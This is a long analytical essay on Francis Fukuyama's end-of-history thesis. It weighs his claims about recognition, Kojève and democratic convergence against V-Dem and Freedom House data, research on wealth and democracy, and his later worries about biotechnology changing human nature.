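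In the closing chapters of the 1992 book, Fukuyama describes several outlets for the desire to be recognized as superior. Someone who would once have led an army can build a company, where losing to a rival can mean bankruptcy but not death. Politicians compete for high office, but they need votes to win it and can lose it at the next election. Scientists compete for discoveries. Mountaineers and racing drivers choose dangers that modern life no longer imposes. He also mentions the empty formal contests that Kojève admired in Japan.

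Fukuyama was not sure that becoming a property developer like Donald Trump, a climber like Reinhold Messner or a politician like George Bush would fully use up people's idealism. In 1992 Trump was his example of ambition that capitalism had made harmless. Trump later moved into politics, and in January 2025 he became president for the second time. According to Hindustan Times' *In the Realm of the Last Man by Francis Fukuyama*, the memoir opens on that inauguration day, and Fukuyama accuses Trump of trying to turn the United States into an authoritarian country. These outlets for ambition are evidently not separate, since money and fame gained in one can bring power in another.

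Fukuyama's larger worry is that people will grow bored with peace. If earlier generations have already won the just causes, he writes, later ones will struggle against those causes "for the sake of struggle". He cites the crowds that welcomed war in 1914 and the Paris students of 1968, who lived in one of the freest and richest countries in the world. Both examples are weaker than they look. Historians have found that the cheering of 1914 came largely from city centres and that many villagers heard the news with dread. Boredom may draw some people to a fight, but it seldom explains why a mass movement succeeds. In 1968 millions of French workers joined the students by going on strike, and they won a large rise in the minimum wage.

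He sees a related danger that liberal principles may weaken the attachments on which liberal societies depend. Citizens need a pride in their institutions that goes beyond calculation, and they learn to cooperate in churches, clubs and ethnic communities that do not treat everyone alike. A liberal state can't order people to feel such loyalties, and it may weaken them if it holds every community to the standard of equal treatment.

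For Fukuyama, this discontent counts against liberal democracy only if another order could cure it, and he doubts that one could. An aristocracy gives a few people superiority by denying everyone else equality, and fascism offers struggle but brings war. He judges liberal democracy by Plato's three parts of the soul and concludes that, of the orders people have tried, it gives the most room to desire, reason and *thymos* together. This defence is more modest and more plausible than Kojève's promise of complete satisfaction.

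### What he claims, and what readers took him to claim

Fukuyama claims without reservation that liberal democracy is the final form of government, writing that "the ideal of liberal democracy could not be improved on". He is more cautious in claiming that countries are converging on it, and he supports this claim with a count of liberal democracies, which rose from 3 in 1790 to 13 in 1900 and 61 in 1990, despite falling from 25 to 13 between 1919 and 1940.

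Fukuyama's count of democracies is generous. He defines democracy by universal and equal adult suffrage, but includes the United States in 1790, when much of the country held slaves, and Singapore, which he describes elsewhere in the book as authoritarian. These cases affect the totals more than the trend.

Fukuyama leaves open whether liberal democracy will last. He named Peru and the Philippines as countries that might return to dictatorship, and in April 1992, a few months after his book appeared, Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, sent in the army and closed Congress. The book ends by comparing humanity to a wagon train strung out along a road. Most of the wagons may reach the same town, but nobody can say whether their passengers will stay there or set out on a longer journey.

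Fukuyama wrote his memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, published in September 2026, partly to correct the popular version of his thesis. He complains that for three decades people have asked him several times a week whether he wants to recant, and that none of them has read past the title. They missed the chapters in which, as he now puts it, he suggested that history "had simply paused on its way to an uncertain future". He stands by his argument, according to Defector's *Francis Fukuyama Is The Last Grandpa*.

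Prospect calls the complaint about Fukuyama's readers fair, but the triumphalism they saw is in the essay. On its first pages, Fukuyama announces "the triumph of the West, of the Western idea" and an unabashed victory for economic and political liberalism, so someone who read half of it in 1989 had good reason to think he was celebrating.

Saying that history has "paused" also blurs the difference between two ways it could restart. Bored citizens could wreck a good order and put nothing better in its place, which would show that liberal democracy is not permanent, though its principle could still be final. Or people could discover a better principle, which would make Fukuyama's main claim false. The essay's closing remark about boredom concerns only the first case. Hindustan Times objects that if Fukuyama can describe every authoritarian reversal as a pause, his thesis becomes hard to disprove.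 The French philosopher Jacques Derrida had made a similar complaint in 1993, accusing Fukuyama of switching between an ideal and the facts to suit his argument.

### What Fukuyama takes from Kojève

Fukuyama, not Kojève, equates the universal and homogeneous state with liberal democracy. Kojève looked for his final state in Napoleon's empire, Stalin's Russia, Eisenhower's America and Tokugawa Japan, and did not make free elections a criterion. He also expected administration to replace politics. If the final state needs only good administrators, Singapore would qualify as well as Switzerland. Fukuyama excludes states like Singapore by holding that citizens also want a government that answers to them, which Kojève never showed.

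Fukuyama also drops Kojève's requirement of a single world state. This avoids Strauss's objection that dissidents would have nowhere to go, but it weakens the case for finality. Fukuyama calls equal recognition rational because it doesn't depend on arbitrary distinctions between groups, as nationalism does. Yet a liberal democracy gives full rights only to its citizens, and most people get their citizenship by birth, which they did nothing to deserve. Kojève saw this as a reason to abolish borders, but Fukuyama keeps them, so his final order retains a distinction that looks arbitrary by his own standard.

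Fukuyama improves on Kojève by dividing *thymos*, the desire for recognition, into a desire to be superior and a desire to be equal. Kojève used a single desire to explain both the master who wants to dominate and the citizen who is content with equality, and he had trouble explaining how one turned into the other. In Fukuyama's account, they want different things, and some people will still want superiority after everyone has equality.

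Fukuyama differs most from Kojève on human nature. Kojève thought that people make themselves through history, and in the 1989 essay Fukuyama credited Hegel with the same view, that human beings have no fixed natural attributes. In the book, however, he writes that liberty and equality are "discoveries about the nature of man as man". Kojève had told Strauss that if human nature exists, Strauss was right. Fukuyama thus combines Kojève's conclusion that history has an end with Strauss's premise that human nature exists, perhaps because he learned about Kojève from a follower of Strauss. The combination is coherent and lets him judge regimes without waiting to see which one wins. But it also makes liberal democracy final only if human nature stays the same, and he later worried that biotechnology might change it.

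### Does the lack of a rival show that no better order is possible?

Fukuyama's most direct argument that liberal democracy is the final form of government is that we can imagine worlds much worse than ours, and improved versions of our own, but not one that is both essentially different and better. He acknowledges that people in earlier ages also thought their own order was the best, but replies that they had not reflected much, whereas we reach this conclusion exhausted, after trying the alternatives.

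The failure to find a better system than liberal democracy is evidence that none exists only if the search was thorough. In the twentieth century people tried fascism and communism, both dictatorships, and abandoned fascism after losing a war. This is good evidence that neither is better than liberal democracy, but it does not show much about systems that nobody has designed yet. Fukuyama himself mentions the French philosopher Condorcet, who in the 1790s divided history into ten stages and accepted that there might be an eleventh that nobody could yet foresee.

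The Mechanism makes this problem worse. Fukuyama holds that science constantly makes new kinds of production possible and that institutions change to suit them. Before factories existed, nobody could have designed a good welfare state for factory workers. If science goes on changing how people work and communicate, it may allow a political order we cannot picture now.

Fukuyama's broad definitions also make his thesis more likely to be true, but less informative about which institutions to keep. He counts as liberal any state that accepts private property and enterprise in principle, from Reagan's America to the Scandinavian social democracies. A country could therefore let workers elect company boards or give everyone a guaranteed income, and he could still count it as a liberal democracy. The New Republic makes the opposite complaint, that he sees the flaws of the present system but will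 not consider a politics beyond it.

The argument from recognition is better because it does not depend on what we can imagine. Once everyone in a state has equal standing, nobody there is left to include, as in Hegel's progression from freedom for one, to freedom for some, to freedom for all. This is a reason to think that equal citizenship is final, and it would hold even if a powerful rival appeared. It does not show that elections and markets in their present form are the best way to provide equal citizenship.

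Fukuyama told the Guardian, in an interview about his memoir, that he would admit he was wrong if China's authoritarian model proved more successful than liberal democracy. This partly answers the charge that nothing could disprove his thesis. But the test needs a measure of success, because China's economy had by then grown faster than that of any large democracy for most of four decades without changing his mind.

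## Has the world converged on liberal democracy since 1989?

Convergence is the part of Fukuyama's thesis that researchers can test by counting democracies, and he made the first count himself. *The Worldwide Liberal Revolution*, a chapter of his 1992 book, lists the world's liberal democracies in eight years. He classed a country as a liberal democracy if it protected civil, religious and political rights in law and held regular multi-party elections by secret ballot, with an equal vote for all adults.

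Fukuyama's count of liberal democracies rose from 3 in 1790 to 61 in 1990, but it fell from 25 to 13 between 1919 and 1940 and from 36 to 30 between 1960 and 1975. He compared these setbacks to recessions, which do not disprove long-term economic growth. If the comparison is right, each low point should be higher than the one before, as 1975 was higher than 1940.

The early figures are too high, mainly because few of these countries let women vote. According to the Hoover Institution, Freedom House, an American organization that rates freedom around the world, judged that no country in 1900 would qualify as a democracy by today's standards. Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist who described the spread of democracy as a series of waves, also sometimes ignored the requirement of universal suffrage, according to *The Three Waves*, a reassessment of his work. Correcting the early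 figures would strengthen Fukuyama's case, because it would make the rise since 1900 steeper.

### Fukuyama's 61 democracies in 2025

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to sort countries into four types. Closed autocracies have no multi-party elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies hold such elections, but without enough free speech, free association or fair voting. Electoral democracies have free and fair elections. Liberal democracies also have courts and legislatures that restrain the government, and protect civil liberties and equality before the law. At the end of 2025 there were 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies.

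Of the 61 entries in Fukuyama's list for 1990, 50 are democracies in this classification. The other eleven are electoral autocracies: India, Mexico, Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela, Nicaragua, El Salvador, Thailand, the Philippines, Singapore and Papua New Guinea. Some of these, especially Singapore, were doubtful entries from the start.

The V-Dem total also includes 37 democracies that were not on Fukuyama's list, among them Taiwan, South Africa, Ghana and Mongolia. About fifteen of these have fewer than a million people, and Fukuyama listed no country that small. Excluding the small countries, the number of democracies has risen from his 61 to about 72 in 35 years, whereas his own count doubled in the fifteen years before 1990. The V-Dem total has also fallen from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87.

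### Why the counts differ

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) uses a simpler method. Its analysts give each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, for a maximum of 100, and rate it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Because they add up the points, a country can offset weak checks on its government with high scores on other questions. The United States scored 81 for 2025, down from 93 in 2005, and is still rated Free. But Nord and colleagues require checks on the executive for their top category, and they downgraded the United States to an electoral democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than fifty years.

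Some differences come from borderline cases. Nord and colleagues estimate that the true number of democracies could be between 74 and 95. Democracy Without Borders (2026) reports that Freedom House also counts 106 electoral democracies, a looser category than Free.

The largest differences appear when researchers count people instead of countries. In *Liberal Democracy as a Global Phenomenon*, Fukuyama (1991) estimated that the 62 countries he counted as democracies that year held about 44 per cent of the world's population. According to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Freedom House report* (2026), 21 per cent of people now live in Free countries, down from 46 per cent two decades ago.

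| Count | Democracies | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Fukuyama, 1991 | 62 | 44% |
| Nord and colleagues, liberal democracies, 2025 | 31 | 7% |
| Nord and colleagues, all democracies, 2025 | 87 | 26% |
| Freedom House, Free, 2025 | 89, including territories | 21% |

India accounts for most of the fall. It has more than a sixth of the world's people, and Freedom House downgraded it to Partly Free in 2020. India should count for more than Timor-Leste if the question is whether humanity is converging, but not if the question is whether countries that adopt liberal democracy keep it. Nord and colleagues calculate that democracy is back to its 1995 level for the average country and its 1978 level for the average person.

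Both organizations depend on expert judgment, and experts may have become gloomier. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at observable measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. V-Dem researchers replied that modern rulers weaken democracy in ways these measures miss. Both sides could be right, since a ruler who captures the courts and the press may still lose an election.

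### Does wealth bring democracy?

If the Mechanism works as Fukuyama described, countries should become more democratic as they grow richer. Lipset's 1959 study is the classic evidence for this. He grouped countries by their political record and compared their average wealth, schooling, industry and city populations. Among European and English-speaking countries, the stable democracies averaged 695 dollars in income per head, and the unstable democracies and dictatorships averaged 308. In Latin America, the more democratic group averaged 171 dollars and the stable dictatorships 119. These averages fit the Mechanism, but they cover only one moment, so they cannot show whether wealth came before democracy.

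In a 1997 article using data on 135 countries from 1950 to 1990, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi asked whether growth turns dictatorships into democracies, or whether democracies appear for many reasons and then survive where people are well off. They found much stronger evidence for the second explanation. A democracy with an income per head below 1,000 dollars had about a 12 per cent chance of falling in any year, and so could expect to last about eight years. No democracy had ever fallen at an income per head above 6,055 dollars, Argentina's level in 1975. According to *The End of History Revisited*, this is close to 14,500 dollars in 2019 money, and the claim was in effect more triumphalist than Fukuyama's.

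Lipset's finding that rich countries are more often democracies could arise simply because democracy lasts longer in them. Suppose that every country starts as a dictatorship and that every dictatorship, rich or poor, has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a democracy each year. Rich democracies never fall, while poor ones have a 12 per cent chance of falling each year. After forty years, about 55 per cent of the rich countries will be democracies but only about 14 per cent of the poor ones, even though wealth did not make any dictatorship more likely to end. If the world works this way, growth makes democracy last but does not bring it about. That would support Fukuyama's claim that liberal democracy is permanent but weaken his argument that countries converge on it.

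Carles Boix and Susan Stokes replied in 2003 that the data started too late. By 1950 most rich countries were already democracies, so their transitions were missing from the sample. Using records from 1850 onwards, they found that higher income did make dictatorships more likely to become democracies, though the effect was weaker after 1950. This result fits the Mechanism best, but it also suggests that the Mechanism was stronger in the century before Fukuyama wrote than in the decades he was trying to predict.

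In 2008, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared questioned whether rising income makes countries more democratic. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but something in the two countries' pasts may explain both differences. The four economists therefore asked whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it becomes richer. They used country fixed effects, a method that removes the influence of everything about a country that stays constant, on data at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000.

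Without this correction, a country with twice the income scored about 5 points higher five years later on a 100-point scale of democracy. With the correction, the difference was under 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Income and democracy did rise together over the past 500 years. The four economists attributed this to countries taking different paths early on, some toward both prosperity and democracy and others toward neither.

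Forty years may be too short to detect a slow process, and Fukuyama always said that the Mechanism works over generations. Even so, the 2008 result is a serious problem for him. He pictured nations as wagons on one road, some further ahead than others. If Acemoglu and his colleagues are right, they are on separate roads, and a country's growth is not evidence that it is getting closer to democracy.

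### China

China has become rich without becoming a democracy. By the World Bank's estimates, its output per person has grown more than tenfold since 1990 and has passed the level of Argentina in 1975. Freedom House gives it 9 points out of 100. This doesn't contradict Przeworski and Limongi, who never claimed that wealth ends dictatorships. It is harder to reconcile with the Mechanism, though China is only one country and its growth may yet have political effects.

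China's history supports half of Fukuyama's argument. Its leaders gave up central planning because it had failed, as the Mechanism predicts. But he also expected an economy based on information and invention to loosen political control. In 1989, according to IEA's *Classics revisited* (2024), he described Chinese reform as "peasants' markets and color television sets". China now leads the world in making electric cars and solar panels, while the party still censors the press and the internet. Advanced industry seems to depend more on markets and engineers than on free speech.

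Fukuyama argued in 1989 that China could stay undemocratic at the end of history as long as it did not claim to represent a higher form of society. In 2017 Xi Jinping told a party congress that China offered a new option to countries that want to develop quickly and keep their independence. A few weeks later he told foreign politicians that China would not export its model or ask anyone to copy it. Xi's claims for China go further than Fukuyama expected, but not nearly as far as the Soviet programme, which presented communism as everyone's future.

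Fukuyama's defenders stress that few people outside China want its system. The New Republic's *Francis Fukuyama Was Right About Liberal Democracy* argues that no serious competitor has captured people's imagination. Quillette's *Fukuyama's Victory* (2022) calls China's zero-COVID policy, which continued long after vaccines were available, a disaster unthinkable in a democracy. The policy does show how slowly a government without critics corrects a mistake. But China's mistakes do not make liberal democracies healthier, and several have deteriorated since 2022.

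The behaviour of dictators is a better test of whether democracy still has a monopoly on legitimacy. A ruler who stages an unfair election implicitly admits that he needs one to appear legitimate. In the V-Dem data, 57 autocracies still hold multi-party elections for the executive, which supports Fukuyama. But the number without such elections rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. Many of these governments came to power in coups and promise elections later, so they do not amount to a rival ideology. If their number keeps rising and the promises stop, Fukuyama will lose one of his best arguments.

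### Huntington's objection and the decline of old democracies

Huntington answered Fukuyama in the autumn of 1989 in an essay, "No Exit: The Errors of Endism". He argued that Fukuyama had mistaken a temporary mood for a permanent condition, and that an ideology can lose followers in one generation and regain them in another. He added that a victorious creed tends to split, as Christianity and Marxism had, so liberals might fight each other. Finally, he thought conflict would outlast any agreement about ideas because it comes from human nature, which is often selfish and irrational.

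His last point does little to weaken Fukuyama's thesis, because Fukuyama himself expected conflict to continue and worried about human nature. The argument about revival has had mixed success. Moldova's Communists returned to power in the 2001 election and governed until 2009, but they did not bring back the one-party state. The IEA, a British free-market think tank, reports a survey in which one in three British millennials chose communism as the ideal economic system. Choosing an answer in a survey requires no commitment, however, and no western country has tried to put that preference into practice.

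The prediction that liberalism and democracy would split has held up best. Liberal democracy combines majority rule with limits on what a majority may do, and a politician can attack the limits in the name of the majority. Prospect's *Democratic tyranny* (1997) described elected governments from Peru to Slovakia that ignored their constitutions. In 2014 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, declared that he was building an "illiberal state". Fukuyama told Five Books that elections still work, but that the rules limiting power are now under the greatest attack.

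Orbán used an election victory in Hungary to change the rules of later elections. His party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution. It then redrew the electoral districts, and in 2014 it kept its two-thirds majority with about 45 per cent of the vote. Freedom House's score for Hungary fell from 93 in 2005 to 65 in 2025. Przeworski and Limongi had found that no democracy fell above a certain income per person, and by 2025 Hungary's income was about twice that level.

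Orbán nevertheless lost power in 2026, after sixteen years, which Fukuyama described to Prospect (2026) as part of a wider pushback against nationalist populism. His defeat complicates the V-Dem classification, because a government that loses office in an election looks less like an autocracy. Przeworski and Limongi defined democracy by whether rulers can lose elections, so by their standard Hungary may never have stopped being a democracy, and it would not be a counterexample to their threshold. But the defeat only begins a recovery, because the officials and judges whom Orbán appointed remain until someone replaces them. A new government that removes them quickly may have to bend the same rules it wants to restore, a problem Poland's government has faced since it defeated the nationalists in 2023.

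Hungary's democracy was only twenty years old when Orbán began to change it, so the decline of the United States is more important evidence. Nord and colleagues find that their index of Congress's power to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, while elections have so far remained stable. Fukuyama admitted, in an interview reported in History News Network's *The man who declared the ‘end of history’ fears for democracy’s future*, that he had once had no theory of how democracies go backward. His book had warned that bored citizens might turn against liberal democracy, which explains why voters might want a strongman but not how one gets past the courts.

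More hopefully, 76 of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005 were still Free twenty years later. So far the oldest democracies have mostly weakened without collapsing. Most of the deterioration was among Partly Free countries, of which 19 became Not Free and only nine became and remained Free. Re: Russia reports that Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, considers today's decline slower and usually less violent than those of the twentieth century.

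### Fifty years, or a cycle

In a 2025 interview, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Joseph Walker asked Fukuyama what China would have to do to falsify his thesis. Fukuyama answered that the liberal democratic model would have failed if, in another fifty years, China was the leading power, as the United States had been, and "everybody wanted to emulate them". He added that "we're halfway there", which he attributed to the failures of democracies as well as China's success.

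This test is better than the one he later gave the Guardian, which depended on China being more successful, because it specifies what kind of success would count. But nobody can apply it until about 2075. "Everybody" also sets the bar too high, since plenty of governments had no wish to copy the United States at the height of its power. A fairer test would be whether countries with a free choice copy China's one-party rule, not just its railways or industrial policy. Vietnam and Laos, the countries most like China, have had communist governments since the 1970s or earlier, and neither chose the system by vote.

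A year later, Fukuyama suggested to Prospect that the end of history may be "a sort of cyclical thing". In his account, people who have lived under dictatorship value liberal government, but their grandchildren have no such memory and start to think, in his Polish example, that Brussels is the real dictator. They experiment with illiberal rule, learn how bad it is and return to liberal democracy.

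Memory of dictatorship may matter, but mixed evidence from Poland suggests that it doesn't reliably make people liberal. Exit polls in the 2023 election showed the nationalist Law and Justice party winning about half of voters over sixty, who remembered communism, and only about one in seven of those under thirty. But in the 2025 presidential election, the youngest voters narrowly preferred the nationalist candidate.

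Accepting a cycle also changes the thesis. In 1992 Fukuyama contrasted his own directional history with Aristotle's view that no regime fully satisfies people, so they keep replacing one with another. He has now moved part of the way toward Aristotle, though he still gives liberal democracy a special place as the regime people return to. On this view liberal democracy is still the final regime, but no longer a permanent one. The theory now needs a time limit, because if a country can leave liberal democracy for any length of time and still be expected to return, no departure could ever disprove it.

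### What would count as a refutation

One usable test of convergence is whether democracy falls to a lower point in this recession than in the last one. V-Dem counts 36 democracies in 1975, so the count would have to fall from 87 to below 36. It is nowhere near that low, but the world is much closer to a new low when democracy is weighted by population, because the average person's level of democracy has already returned to that of 1978.

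The claim that liberal democracy is permanent would be false if a rich, long-established democracy became a dictatorship and stayed one for a generation. Hungary came closer to this than most scholars thought possible in 1997. The United States would be a far stronger case, but one bad presidency is too short to meet this test.

The claim that liberal democracy is the final form of government is the hardest to test, because neither a coup nor a rigged election shows that people have found something better. The evidence would have to come from citizens who had lived in a working liberal democracy, replaced it, and still preferred the replacement while free to read its critics, vote against it and leave. Few people have ever been in that position. The test is also hard to apply because a system that allowed all this would have kept many of the freedoms that define liberal democracy. A system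 that removed them might be better, but its citizens could not safely say otherwise.

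## Biotechnology, artificial intelligence and the restart of history

Fukuyama thinks liberal democracy is the final form of government because it suits human nature better than any other order. This comparison assumes that people's basic needs stay the same, and he came to doubt that they always will. If science could change human nature, some other order might suit the changed people better.

He reached this conclusion in 1999 in "Second Thoughts", an article he wrote when the editor of *The National Interest* asked him to look back on his essay after ten years. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary, *History Begins Again*, he did not think that Russia's stalled reforms or Asia's financial crisis had damaged his thesis. He thought its "true weakness" was that history cannot end while natural science continues, and science was about to let people alter human nature. Fukuyama (2002),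 in *Our Posthuman Future*, the book that grew out of the article, calls this the only criticism he could not refute.

The weakness comes from Fukuyama's own theory, in which science drives history through the Mechanism. In 1992 he had asked what would happen if humanity lost its science, and now he asked what would happen if science continued to advance. In a talk on the book at the Carnegie Council, Fukuyama (2002) explained why human nature matters so much to politics. Marx, he said, expected people to be altruistic towards the whole species, but they care mostly about their relatives and friends, so societies that abolished private property failed. Governments tried to change people with labour camps and propaganda and failed because of human nature, but drugs and genetic engineering might work.

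This limits the thesis without refuting it. Liberal democracy could still be the best order for people as they are now, though that claim would no longer hold for people whose nature had changed. The biologist E. O. Wilson, replying to the 1999 article, doubted that people would change that much, because he expected moral argument to stop them from going beyond gene therapy and minor enhancement.

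### Drugs that change behaviour

Fukuyama takes his picture of the danger of biotechnology from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which the government breeds people in castes and keeps them happy with a drug called soma. Nobody is in pain, and almost nobody objects. Like Nietzsche's last men, Huxley's characters would choose to keep their society.

Fukuyama thought real drugs were already moving in this direction. Prozac and similar antidepressants raise serotonin in the brain, and he pointed out that a monkey's serotonin also rises when it becomes the leader of its troop. He therefore called Prozac a political drug. As The New Republic's *Keeping Up With the Cloneses* explains, he connected the self-esteem these drugs seem to produce with the desire for recognition. Ritalin, which helps restless children concentrate, came as close to an agent of social control as he could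 imagine, although well-meaning parents and teachers were the ones giving it to children.

The antidepressant example is a problem for the idea that the best order is the one that satisfies people. If a pill can make people feel respected, a dictator could hand it out, and his subjects would be as content as free citizens. To deny that such a dictatorship is as good as a free society, Fukuyama has to say that people's self-respect should come from actually being respected by others. His test then depends on a judgment about how people ought to live, which a survey of citizens' satisfaction could not settle.

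There is little evidence that these drugs have changed politics. spiked's *Body politics* (2002) denied that they came out of recent advances in brain science, and Ritalin, at least, had been on sale since the 1950s. The magazine also quotes Fukuyama's prediction that the drugs were producing a "self-satisfied and socially compliant" personality. By 2015–2018 about 13 per cent of American adults were taking antidepressants, yet American politics had become angrier.

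### Long lives and old ideas

Fukuyama expects longer lives to slow political change. He thinks people form their outlook by about thirty and seldom alter it much afterwards, so societies change when one generation replaces another. If people routinely lived to 150, several generations would compete for the same posts, and the oldest would hold the best ones. He also thinks a dictator's subjects might have to wait decades for him to die, as Spaniards waited for Franco and Cubans for Castro.

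Much of this could happen without any breakthrough. The book cites an estimate that half of all Italians would be over 58 by 2050 even if nobody found a way to slow ageing. Medicine may also keep people alive after their minds have failed. By Fukuyama's figures, about one person in a hundred has Alzheimer's disease at 65 and one in six at 85.

There is good evidence that prominent people can hold a field back. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found in a 2019 study that when a leading life scientist died early, outsiders published more in that scientist's field, and their papers were unusually likely to become influential. But populations can change their minds much faster than generations replace each other. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021.

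One of Fukuyama's predictions has also failed. In 2002 he said that only Russians over 65 voted Communist and that the party would disappear when they died. By the official count, the party won about 19 per cent of the vote in the 2021 parliamentary election, when the youngest of those voters were 84. It had found younger supporters, many of whom wanted to protest against the government.

When Walker suggested in 2025 that the benefits of longer lives might outweigh the drawbacks, Fukuyama replied that much of what old people know becomes rigid and out of date. He accepted that nobody wants to die but still called life extension a social disaster. However, a society can replace its leaders through term limits and compulsory retirement, which do much less harm than relying on death. In the book, Fukuyama himself suggests that long-lived societies would have to move older people into lower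 positions and retrain them. The problem of entrenched leaders is worst in dictatorships, which rarely enforce term limits or retirement rules against their rulers.

### Factor X

Fukuyama's most serious worry is about equal rights. In his talk he recalled Thomas Jefferson's remark, near the end of his life, that nature had not produced some people with saddles on their backs and others "booted and spurred" to ride them. Americans once denied the vote to women and black people because they supposedly lacked the necessary abilities. In Fukuyama's account, they gained political rights partly because science showed that this claim was false. If parents could buy genetic advantages for their children, the claim might become true of some future group.

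To explain what people have in common, Fukuyama asks what is left of a person after removing everything accidental, such as looks, class, race, sex and talent. He calls the remainder Factor X. Any being that has it deserves a minimum of respect, and adults who have it deserve political rights. Christians can say that Factor X comes from God. Kant located it in the capacity for moral choice, but his account requires a free will outside ordinary cause and effect, which most scientists reject. Many Darwinians deny that humans have an essence, because species keep changing.

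Fukuyama's own answer is that Factor X is the combination of reason, language, moral choice, sociability, consciousness and emotion, none of which would be enough alone. He gives particular weight to emotion and borrows a thought experiment from the political theorist Robert McShea, in which you meet two creatures on a desert island, both able to talk and reason. One has a lion's body and human emotions, and the other has a human body and a lion's emotions. Most people would rather befriend the first.

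A class that bought genetic advantages for its children would differ from today's rich, who can leave their children money but can't make them clever. Successful people today can also see that they were lucky, which helps them sympathize with those who were not. Fukuyama thought that children whose parents had chosen their genes might regard their success as deserved and themselves as a different kind of creature. He expected people to fight over this inequality with guns and bombs. The state could forbid enhancement, which he preferred, or it could pay to improve the children of the poor, which would bring back state eugenics in a new form.

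### Does equality depend on a shared nature?

A listener at the Carnegie Council pointed out that people are already born with very different abilities, and that the law treats them as equals anyway. Fukuyama answered that today's differences do not sort people into identifiable groups and tend to even out over generations. This is a good answer, but it implies that genetic castes would threaten equality because their members would live apart and feel little for one another, whether or not they still shared Factor X.

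In the book, Fukuyama admits that nobody agrees on a precise list of the qualities in Factor X, and that people have them in different amounts. He opposes ranking citizens by these amounts because the people who do the ranking usually favour themselves. The same caution would apply if some citizens had edited genes. If Factor X is a minimum that nearly everyone reaches, enhanced people would reach it and others still would too. If a person's rights depend on how much of it they have, people are already unequal.

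When Walker asked him about Neanderthals, Fukuyama moved towards the view that rights come in degrees. He said that a species whose minds never developed beyond those of seven-year-olds should be protected from cruelty but probably should not have the vote. By the same reasoning, beings far cleverer than we are could treat us as we treat children.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan answers this in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009). He argues that the equal standing of persons depends on a threshold, roughly the ability to give reasons and respond to them, and that greater intelligence above it does not raise a person's standing. Adults with very different IQs now have equal rights on this basis. He does not claim that enhanced people would respect the principle.

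In "Human Nature and Enhancement", published in the same year, Buchanan attacks the use of human nature as a moral guide. He argues that human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones, so changing it is not wrong in itself. People can also judge which traits are bad, so they must have some standard besides human nature. Fukuyama's best reply is that good and bad traits are connected. Without suffering and death, he writes, there would be no compassion or courage, and a person who has faced neither "has no depth". This is a reason to be careful about removing aggression or grief, but it does little to justify keeping dementia.

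Fukuyama repeated his warning in 2004 in "Transhumanism", his contribution to a *Foreign Policy* feature on the world's most dangerous ideas. He called transhumanism, which seeks to overcome human limits through technology, a "strange liberation movement". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, replied in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) that posthumans could have full moral status without reducing anyone else's. He pointed out that a hunter-gatherer might already consider us posthuman. He also argued that modern societies keep the peace among people of widely different abilities, so adding some enhanced people need not end that peace.

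Bostrom makes a convincing case that we should respect posthumans. Fukuyama fears that posthumans would not respect us, and there is less reassurance in history on this point, because powerful groups have often extended respect to others only under pressure. But the remedy is to keep power and access to enhancement widely shared, and people can argue for this without defining Factor X. June Carbone's review *Toward a More Communitarian Future?* similarly finds Fukuyama's warning compelling but his plan for governing biotechnology less so.

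### Edited babies and screened embryos

Gene editing of embryos is the technology closest to Fukuyama's fear, because children pass the changes on to their descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. His edits did not reproduce the natural gene variant he was trying to copy. A third edited child was born in 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in China since 2021.

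This only partly fits Fukuyama's view that Asian societies have fewer inhibitions about such work than Western ones. The first experiments took place in China, but the state punished those responsible. In 2025 Walker still counted only three edited children. Fukuyama told him that more would come, because it is "such an obvious path for somebody with a lot of money and ambition". That year American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos, while three organizations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

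Parents can already choose among embryos, as wealthy parents do in one of the book's scenarios. Companies now offer to score embryos for disease risks and, in some cases, for likely intelligence. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of about ten embryos would add roughly 2.5 IQ points on average. Better genetic scores would raise that figure, but even a gain several times larger would leave the chosen children well within the ordinary range of intelligence. Creating a separate genetic class would require much stronger tools or many generations of marriage only within the group.

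Fukuyama cites South Korea as evidence that governments can control such choices. In the early 1990s, parents there who wanted sons used prenatal tests to select them, and by his figures 122 boys were born for every 100 girls. After the government began enforcing its laws against the practice, the ratio moved back towards normal. Koreans' preference for sons also weakened in those years, so enforcement may not explain the whole change.

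### No end of history without an end of technology

Fukuyama told Walker that technology in general drives history, so history could end only if technology stopped developing. This was a broader claim than he had made in 1999. Nineteenth-century industry strengthened central governments because it needed mass production. People expected the internet to spread power, but he now thinks it did this too well and destroyed the shared body of facts that democracies depend on. In *Our Posthuman Future* he had called the personal computer the opposite of Orwell's Big Brother and thought biotechnology more consequential. In 2025 he admitted that he had not imagined how disruptive the internet would be.

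The broader claim is a bigger problem for convergence than for finality. The internet can make democracy harder to run without making another order better for human beings. But the Mechanism was supposed to push all societies in one direction. If one technology favours central power, the next favours voters and a third favours liars, then technology still drives historical change, but not in any one direction.

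### Machines, feelings and political judgement

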